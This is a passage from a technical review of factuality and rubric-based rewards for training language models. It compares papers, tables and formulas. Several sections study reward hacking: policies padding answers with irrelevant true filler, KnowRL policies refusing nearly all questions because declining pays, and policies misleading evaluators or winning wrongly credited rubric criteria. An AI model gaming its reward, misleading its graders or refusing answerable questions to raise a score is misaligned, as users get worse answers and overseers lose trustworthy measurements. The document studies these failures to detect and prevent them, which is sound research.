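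A count of supported facts is only a rough substitute for recall, because it does not show whether the answer contains the facts that matter. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each training question from the base model and checked their claims against Wikipedia. They made a checklist from the supported claims, leaving out duplicates and unimportant ones. The reward combines three scores: how much of the checklist an answer covers, how accurate it is on those items, and a small trained model's estimate of how likely its claims are to be true. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

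The checklist contains only facts that the base model already produces at least occasionally. The reward therefore encourages the policy to use its existing knowledge rather than learn new facts. Computing the reward requires no searches during training. Scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for a parallel version of FActScore.

The researchers varied the weights in training runs on Qwen2.5 14B. In the table, recall is measured on the LongWiki benchmark, and the win rate is against the base model on LongFact.

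| Main part of the reward | FActScore | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 46.8% | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness equally | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% |

The policy with the highest FActScore usually lost to the untrained model, and its recall had fallen by almost half. The other two win rates were measured against a weak opponent, a base model that had never been trained to follow instructions and had only ten examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues also used FActScore itself as the reward for a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. FActScore rose from 48.7% to 57.6%, but recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472 and the win rate was 29.6%.

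### An all-or-nothing reward

Precision is a flawed reward partly because it gives partial credit, which lets a policy make up for a false claim by adding safe ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit. Its evaluator, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against passages from web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

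This also avoids the errors that come from splitting an answer into claims, and it scored two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. However, its standard differs from FActScore's because it accepts claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, as well as the answer "I don't know".

The reward still favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, a 30-claim answer has a 4% chance of earning the reward and a 10-claim answer has a 35% chance. The padded Marant biography would also get the full reward, while the informative one would get nothing if the passages contradicted any of its three unsupported facts. The researchers relied on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original style. With too weak a penalty, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

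With a suitable penalty, the results were better than with a continuous VeriScore reward. The table shows them for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Before training | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (a language model's preference) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
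| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The two rewards had similar effects on long answers, but only the continuous one caused a large drop on AlpacaEval. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6. Much of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. A third policy, trained on a holistic score from 0 to 10, made more errors in long answers than before training (65.4%), so checking facts provided a benefit that a general quality score did not.

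The comparison may make the all-or-nothing reward look better than it is. The researchers mention no relevance term in the continuous reward, and experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues show how much that term matters. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, yet the continuous run lost 23% on AlpacaEval. It is unclear whether they applied this rule equally to both runs.

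A yes-or-no score is not enough by itself either. A version that gave 1 to every answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 still lowered the quality of the policy's answers. Under that version, an answer can get full reward with up to half its claims unsupported, so most of the leniency that the strict reward removes is still there.

#### A comparison by other researchers

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method. They measured F1, with recall based on a fixed expected number of correct claims. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

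| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards gave nearly equal results for every model, and neither helped the smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their biography figures imply that F1 rose from about 35% to 51%, if 20 correct claims count as full recall. Luo and colleagues found a change from 39.90% to 40.05% on biographies with Qwen3-8B. The two groups used different training prompts, and baselines often receive less tuning than the method a paper proposes. Either could explain the gap, but the benefit evidently depends on more than the choice of reward.

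### Reproducing five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods and then compared them on the same model. FLAME uses DPO with pairs ranked by factual precision. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. They call the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues FactGRPO. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions with known answers, and both give credit for declining to answer.

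None of the five reproduced in full:

- **FLAME** scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9. However, it won only 37.7% of comparisons with ordinary training, where the original paper reported 51.2%. The researchers had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge.
- **FactAlign** improved F1 by 2.7 points with the model its developers had released. A retrained version, without part of the original data, lost 2.6 points.
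- **KnowRL** raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 2.00% to 5.71%, similar to the published gain. The measure leaves out refusals, and the released model refused 93% of the questions. It got two of 500 right, compared with nine for the original model.
- **FactGRPO** raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9.
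- **FAITH** gained 0.33 points on average instead of 1.20 and never declined to answer.

KnowRL's refusals follow from its reward, which gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a policy has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Declining earns more reward on average whenever p is below two-thirds, which is the case on nearly all questions for a model that gets 2% right. One of the researchers' own runs avoided collapsing into refusal, but four others ended with refusal rates of 97–100%.

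The FactGRPO result is weak evidence against the method because the run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Amatya and colleagues themselves say they did not test the method as published.

#### The common benchmark

To compare the methods directly, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one. They scored long answers with VeriScore, both as usual and after removing claims irrelevant to the prompt. For biographies, they calculated F1 by counting 20 supported claims as full recall. TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

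| Policy | Claims per biography | Precision | F1, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.036 | 17.0% |

Among policies that still write proper biographies, only FactGRPO improved significantly, with a gain of 0.017 in F1, and that gain is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 claims instead of 20. On a second set of long-form prompts, no method improved significantly. Online and offline methods did about equally well. Reinforcement learning or preference training changed little compared with the earlier supervised training, which had already set the length and format of the answers.

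#### What the rewards favoured

FactGRPO's reward gives credit for true claims that do not address the prompt, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one policy trained without the reward's relevance term wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. Restoring the relevance term changed little because it adds at most 0.1. The average reward rose with the number of filler claims with or without the term.

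Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, compared with 36–46% across all the models that wrote long answers. A policy could hack this reward, but this short training run does not show that the reward increased the use of filler.

KnowRL's factuality reward term had no effect on free-form prompts because it looks up a Wikipedia article by title, and open questions don't come with a title. The policy also never produced the tags that the format term checks for. Only the reward term based on whether an answer was correct, wrong or declined still varied, and KnowRL's biographies became longer and less precise.

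FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to three during supervised training on short answers, before the policy had received any reward. The reward therefore probably did not cause the brevity, but it also failed to correct it. FAITH's reward model can accept an answer that contains only part of the correct one, so a single word may earn full credit. FAITH also has the highest precision in the table, so precision is a poor measure of whether a biography is useful.

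### Who judged the trained policies

Except for the human raters that Tian and colleagues hired, the evaluators in these experiments were all language models. Some tests were still fairly independent of the training. Chen, Asai and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to find contradictions in whole answers during training, then tested with OpenAI models that checked whether individual claims were supported. The fall in errors is therefore unlikely to be due only to a quirk of one evaluator.

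Amatya and colleagues also tested the fact-checker, VeriScore, on claims from trained policies. Two of them labelled 300 claims, 50 from the original model and 50 from each trained policy, without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these figures don't give the error rate for a typical answer. They do suggest that the policies had not learned to produce many false claims that VeriScore would accept, at least after short training runs.

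The source of evidence had a larger effect than any of the five methods. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the policies that wrote long answers, and moved FLAME and FactGRPO from slightly below the original model to above it.

Language models and human raters therefore seem to have still agreed reasonably well on single facts after training. The original studies often found large gains in precision, but these were much less reliable when other researchers repeated the work. Agreement on facts did not ensure better answers, because a policy could raise its score by adding irrelevant facts or leaving out difficult ones. The rewards that avoided this added a judgment of the whole answer, a checklist or a penalty for changing too much, and language models again judged whether the answers were better.

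Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human validation and attribute this to cost, citing the $4 per response that Min and colleagues paid. Checking 200 answers at that price would cost $800, which is little compared with the cost of a training run that used dozens of GPUs.

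## Training experiments that reward rubric scores

Many things people want in an answer, such as practical advice or a clear argument, cannot be checked against an encyclopaedia. Researchers have tried to reward these qualities by scoring each one separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) used human labels for different kinds of error, such as irrelevance and factual mistakes, and trained a separate reward model for each. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to score responses on several aspects, which produced data for preference training.

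FLASK and Prometheus date from the same year, but their developers presented them as evaluation tools. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) note that most such work used the evaluator only for evaluation. The rubrics developers now use as rewards usually contain criteria written for a single prompt, as FLASK-Hard's checklists did, and the evaluator answers yes or no to each criterion instead of choosing a level from 1 to 5. Shan and Shao describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse. The training results below are therefore only indirect evidence about how FLASK or Prometheus would work as a reward, and the agreement figures from 2023 do not apply to the newer rubrics.

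### Calculating a rubric reward

Rao and Callison-Burch give a version of the formula that allows penalties. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The evaluator's verdict vᵢ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With W₊ as the sum of the positive weights,

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / W₊,

and any result below 0 counts as 0. The table applies an invented rubric to the original biography of Ilse Marant, which gave the wrong opening date for her bridge.

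| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Corvel Bridge as her design | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Explains that engineers across Europe copied the design | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Mentions the Halden Medal | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Gives a date that conflicts with the encyclopaedia | −2 | Met | −2 |

The points add up to 2 and the positive weights to 6, so the reward is 2/6, or 0.33. Correcting or deleting the date would raise it to 4/6, or 0.67, as would keeping the wrong date and adding a sentence about the bridge's influence. The one-sentence biography ("Ilse Marant was a Belgian engineer") gets 0. If that sentence also gave a wrong year of birth, the formula would yield −2/6, which counts as 0, so the harmless sentence and the false one would get the same reward in training.

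Negative criteria are also easy to misread because "met" means that the response has the fault. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* says that the original grading prompts for ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research reports, led to inaccurate readings of negative criteria. A developer can avoid this by rewording the last criterion as "Gives no date that conflicts with the encyclopaedia", with a weight of +2. This adds 2 to every biography's total and raises the maximum to 8. GRPO uses only relative scores, so the change makes no difference to it except where a total would have been cut off at 0.

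Bhattarai and colleagues use partial credit instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so a criterion with a weight of 3 can earn anything from 0 to 3 points. They also calculate how much a weighted rubric reduces random errors by the evaluator. If the errors are independent and equally large, the rubric averages them as well as

(w₁ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

equally weighted criteria would. For weights of 3, 2 and 1 this is 36/14, or about 2.6 criteria. A rubric with twenty criteria may therefore be little steadier than one with five if a few of them have most of the weight.

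#### Other ways to combine criteria

With a weighted sum, several minor merits can offset a serious error. StepFun's own benchmark gives a finance or law report zero if it contains an error that experts consider fatal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used a weighted average for simplicity but say it is not the best way to combine criteria.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, take a weighted average of continuous scores. Shan and Shao report that this method writes a checklist for each instruction and trains the policy with DPO. A developer can instead show the evaluator the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, which leaves the weighting to the evaluator. This may handle fatal errors better than a sum. However, Feuer and colleagues found that criterion scores often explained only part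 of an evaluator's overall verdict, so a developer using an overall score would know less about what the policy is learning.

### Rubrics compared with one overall score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubric rewards in medicine and science and compared several ways of combining the criteria. They used a language model to write each rubric from the question and a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* sorts the criteria into four categories:

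- **Essential** criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, without which the response is invalid.
- **Important** criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- **Optional** criteria cover style and extra depth.
- **Pitfall** criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

The baseline evaluator rated each response directly on a Likert scale, such as 1 to 5. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than such baselines on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a HealthBench score of 0.30 to 0.39, and a 7% gain would raise accuracy on the science questions from 40% to 42.8%.

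The larger gain is on HealthBench, which closely resembles the training because a language model grades responses against a rubric. However, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and its grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. GPQA-Diamond has exact answers, so scores there depend on correctness rather than an evaluator's judgment. But the instructions for writing the training rubrics call for an Essential criterion with the final answer, such as "The final answer is (B)", when the question requires one. Part of the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond may therefore come from rewarding correct answers, which does not require a detailed rubric. Neither test used human ratings of the trained policies.

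Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics improved smaller evaluators' alignment and made performance depend less on evaluator size, which would make training cheaper.

#### Rubrics based on documents

Bhattarai and colleagues applied the idea to about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A 120-billion-parameter model generated questions with rubrics of 5 to 10 criteria, and a 20-billion-parameter model scored the answers. The evaluator's prompt included the relevant passage from the document, but the policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, received only the question. The evaluator therefore had the kind of reference material that improved agreement in the 2023 studies, while the policy had to answer from what it had learned.

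After training with GRPO, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on questions it had not seen, again as scored by a model using a rubric. More independent evidence comes from GSM8K and MATH, which are sets of mathematics problems with exact answers, and from two versions of GPQA. The policy improved on all four, although none of them used the training documents. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that training on criteria such as precision and step-by-step justification gave the policy habits that are useful on other tasks. On these tests they compared the policy only with the model before training, so the results do not show whether a single overall score would have produced the same improvement.

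Rubrics can also supplement exact answers in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which rewarding exact answers on closed questions and rubric scores on open ones was more effective than using either reward alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalize faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer, which a check of the final answer would miss.

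### Distinguishing good answers from better ones

Once a policy is fairly good, most of its answers meet the obvious criteria. Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluator's mistakes about the best answers then matter far more than its mistakes about poor ones. As in the earlier calculation, they assume that training reweights each answer's probability, here by e^(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. They also assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong answers. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u, the average quality after training is

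∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

This average is also the win rate, the chance that an answer from the trained policy is better than a random answer from the starting policy. The table gives the win rate for three hypothetical evaluators with β = 0.1.

| Evaluator | Pairs in the right order | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 100% | 90% |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 75% | 90% |
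| Reverses the order of the better half | 75% | 60% |

The two faulty evaluators have the same pairwise accuracy and the same correlations with true quality, so an ordinary agreement study could not distinguish them. But training gives more than 99% of the probability to answers that score in the top half, so mistakes in the bottom half hardly matter. This is a good reason to measure an evaluator's agreement with people separately on strong answers, and it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that pairs of good and very good answers best predicted PPO results.

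The calculation assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out biases like the preference for length discussed earlier. It also covers only answers that the starting policy could already give.

#### Refining the rubric with strong answers

To make rubrics more accurate for the best responses, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric from the prompt, with weights from 1 to 3. A language model then compared two strong responses and added or refined criteria to separate them. In the full version, the model scored a pool of 16 responses from various strong models, compared the two with the highest scores, and repeated the process with the improved rubric. For one medical question, two responses tied until the rubric required them to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

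The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check answers against the criteria. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from several models.

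| Training | General prompts | Medicine | Finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
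| Rubric refined with four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Refining the rubric improved results in every column, but training with the initial rubric did worse than simple imitation on general and medical prompts. The best rubrics also depended on answers from much stronger models, so the policy was learning from those models indirectly.

GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The researchers followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in using one model for both roles, so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the final judge would not affect the results. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, but it is still a rubric applied by a model.

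Even the refined rubrics were not very accurate on the pairs that mattered most, which were answers from Qwen3-8B. On these, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined rubric 49.2%. The researchers counted ties as wrong, so these figures are not worse than guessing, but the best rubric still failed to identify the preferred answer in about half of the pairs. On pairs from the weaker base model, accuracy was between 66% and 70%.

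The researchers also ran longer training in medicine and finance. With the initial rubric, or one refined with a single pair, the win rate and the benchmark score peaked early and then fell rapidly. Rubrics refined with four varied pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it, so researchers still have to decide when to stop training, even with detailed criteria.

### Splitting broad criteria

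A criterion that every answer meets provides no information for training, and two criteria that measure nearly the same quality count it twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to remove both problems in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* with a procedure called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure stops after rejecting 15 new criteria.

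One filter rejects criteria that overlap with existing ones. Another rejects any criterion that favours responses from Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's response is better. This second filter may remove some valid criteria, such as one about brevity if the weaker model writes shorter answers.

The procedure also reduces the weights of correlated criteria. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, equal weights would give two-thirds of the total to what is almost a single quality. Shen and colleagues calculate the weights as Σ^(−1/2) times a list of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores. In this example, if each score has a variance of 1, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which lowers the overlapping pair's share to 60%. The calculation needs no human labels, but it cannot distinguish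 redundant criteria from criteria that overlap because good answers tend to be good in both respects.

#### Agreement before training

Shen and colleagues first tested the rubrics on two sets of fixed response pairs. The first, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The second has about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, taken from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The table shows how accurate GPT-4o was as the evaluator.

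| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o agreed with people much less often with a simple rubric than without one. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which had worked well in training, did not improve agreement with human preferences either, and only the recursive rubrics did. Switching from a holistic score to a rubric therefore does not necessarily improve agreement with people.

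Much of the improvement on JudgeBench came from the sample responses. In the main test, half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all of them came from GPT-4o, accuracy with adjusted weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. A rubric based on another strong model's answers may contain parts of the correct solution, as a reference answer would.

#### Results after training

The researchers then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 real user prompts. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with roughly 10–20% for two earlier rubric methods. These percentages are weak evidence of quality because each method scores responses with its own rubrics. The recursive procedure also replaces easy criteria with harder ones, so its initial scores are probably lower. A reward that rises from 0.30 to 0.75 has increased by 150%, while one that starts at 0.70 and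 cannot exceed 1 can increase by at most 43%.

Tests on other rubrics are more informative. The recursive method with adjusted weights scored highest overall on BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark with criteria for each prompt, with 82.8% for Qwen and 71.1% for Llama. On the hard part of HealthBench, Qwen gained 16.0 percentage points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. The policy seems to have improved more at covering what was asked than at being accurate, which is a plausible result of rewarding a long list of specific points.

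Shen and colleagues conclude that their policies are better aligned with human preferences, but they tested only the evaluator against human preferences. Both tests of the trained policies use rubrics scored by a model. The evaluator's agreement with people and the policies' scores both improved, but these results do not show that people would prefer the new answers.

### A small run with a second evaluator

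Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether an improvement would persist when a different model graded the answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts that each contained several instructions. Experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards, scoring about 12,800 training answers for about $12 in total.

They evaluated the policy on 81 separate prompts every five steps and reported the best of ten checkpoints. That checkpoint's average score was 0.795, up from 0.756 before training, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The gain was largest for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The answers also became a third shorter on average, so length does not explain the higher score.

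A gain of 0.039 is small enough that selecting the best checkpoint could account for part of it. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the change in the average score. If training had no effect and the errors in the ten comparisons were independent, the best checkpoint would still appear about 0.026 better than the original model. The apparent gain from selection would probably be smaller than that, because every comparison used the same prompts and starting scores, so the errors were probably not independent. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that their p-value of 0.032 does not account for the selection.

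They then generated new answers from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain fell to 0.023 (p = 0.243), which is compatible with a smaller real improvement or none. Because both the answers and the evaluator had changed, this test also can't show whether the first gain depended on Gemini. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions about matters such as punctuation, the policy did as well or better in eight of nine categories, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

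The same paper contains a clearer example of a result that depended on the evaluator. The researchers used the rubric verdicts as feedback to revise a model's written instructions for reviewing scientific papers, without training the model. Gemini 3 Flash gave reviews based on the revised instructions 0.85 and those based on experts' instructions 0.82, while GPT-5.4-mini gave them 0.74 and 0.78, respectively. Both graders scored the revised instructions much higher than the vague ones the researchers had started with. The comparison with the experts' instructions was inconclusive because it covered only ten papers and the confidence intervals for Gemini's scores overlapped.

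### Reports from developers

Developers also use rubric rewards to train released models, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2 (2025). Zhang and colleagues describe Kimi K2's method as self-critique that weighs the criteria against the model's internal priors. The weights therefore do not have to be fixed in advance, but a model that grades its own answers may overlook the same errors it makes when writing them.

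StepFun's Step-DeepResearch is a 32-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. To create training tasks, StepFun had a language model write a hidden task summary and a weighted rubric, then a user request to match them. The developers discarded a task if the role of any criterion, such as an explicit requirement or a penalty, changed between the two steps. An independent model also checked that the request and the rubric still matched the original summary.

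StepFun considered a large model too expensive to use as the evaluator during reinforcement learning, because applying a full rubric to one report would have taken dozens of calls. It therefore trained a dedicated evaluator. A strong model scored reports against their rubrics and explained its scores, and the evaluator learned to reproduce these judgments, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. StepFun then used the evaluator's verdicts as the reward for training the policy with PPO. It observed that agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the ability of the evaluator.

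The reward rose steadily during training, and the finished model scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, where a language model applies criteria written by experts. StepFun also had people compare reports without knowing which model had written them. StepFun's model won or tied against Google's Gemini DeepResearch on 47 of 70 requests. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the rubric reward, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

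StepFun compared two versions of its own model in this way, one with an earlier training stage called mid-training and one without. The version with mid-training won 30 comparisons and lost 21, with 19 ties. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. More importantly for rubric rewards, the comparison did not measure whether people preferred the reports written after reinforcement learning to those written before it.

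An earlier version of the model scored 57 on ResearchRubrics, which StepFun considered high, but human evaluators found that its reports tended to collect fragments of information without analysing them. StepFun blames checklist scoring, which measures whether key points are present but not whether the report connects them into an argument. When the developers told the model to use fewer lists and offer deeper insights, it often stopped writing too early and left out required information.

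StepFun eventually changed the training data, adding a step that turned research notes into connected paragraphs and limited bullet points. A language model then compared the new reports with the old ones and kept only the new ones that had better analysis and no loss of coverage. StepFun also tried having models such as Gemini write rubrics from exemplary reports, which people then revised. The scores did not match the impressions of human evaluators, and the rubrics needed so much rewriting that the method saved little work.

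## Experiments that check the training evaluator against stronger ones

A rising reward can mean either better answers or reward hacking. To tell these apart, researchers save the policy at regular intervals during training and have a stronger evaluator grade each saved version. The policy never receives the stronger evaluator's scores, so it cannot learn that evaluator's weaknesses directly. The answers are probably improving if both scores rise, but the policy is probably hacking the reward if only the training evaluator's score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design for reward models in 2022, and several groups applied it to prompted evaluators and rubrics in 2026.

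Cost is the usual reason for not training with the stronger evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score every training answer and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks, because Claude costs 20 to 25 times as much per token.

### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu and colleagues tested whether an evaluator's agreement with a standard predicts how well it works in training. The standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to reproduce these scores. All the evaluators therefore learned the same preferences, which gpt-oss-120b later used to judge the policies.

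Some of the evaluators gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in writing. The reasoning evaluators learned to imitate the standard's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81 for each predicted score, so a score that was three points off earned 0.89. Reinforcement learning mainly taught them to follow the required format.

For each evaluator, the table shows its agreement with the standard (Krippendorff's alpha on 738 fixed examples) and the standard's scores for the policies trained with that evaluator.

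| Evaluator | Agreement | Standard's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without the imitation stage | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 0.799 | Fell more severely than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 0.860 | Better than with brief reasoning, worse than with long reasoning |
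| 4B, long reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement with the standard predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14B evaluator with rubrics agreed best, but policies trained with it hacked the reward, while the scores of policies trained with the 4B reasoning evaluator, which agreed less well, kept rising. Most policies eventually received close to the maximum score from their own training evaluator, so that score did not reveal the reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning evaluators only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Evaluators that compared pairs of answers showed the same contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning, although their accuracies were 94.8% with reasoning and 90.0% without it.

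The standard had written a separate rubric for each prompt. Giving these rubrics to an untrained 14B evaluator raised its agreement from 0.417 to 0.609, but after training they added only 0.019. The evaluator still gave one overall score, so the experiment does not show whether scoring each criterion separately would have helped.

When the researchers read the answers, however, they found that the policies trained with reasoning evaluators had scored high by misleading the standard. GPT-4.1 also rated such answers highly on another benchmark. The experiment therefore can't show that reasoning evaluators train better policies. These evaluators may have learned the standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, in which case a policy that exploited the evaluator would also exploit the standard. That would explain why evaluators without the imitation stage produced ordinary reward hacking.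 A reference evaluator is a more independent check if it had no part in creating the training evaluator.

### Counting credits that a panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three reference evaluators from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One run in each field used GPT-4o-mini as the training evaluator, and another used gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their standard. The four runs otherwise had the same settings.

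The panel and the training evaluator judged the same answers against the same criteria, so a gap between their scores can only come from their verdicts. To measure what the policy was learning from wrong verdicts, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. They looked at criteria that the training evaluator credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

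(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Suppose the rubric for the Marant biography gives two points for explaining that engineers across Europe copied her bridge and one for mentioning her medal. The training evaluator newly credits both, but the whole panel rejects the first. The exploitation rate is then 2/3, or 67%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
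|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

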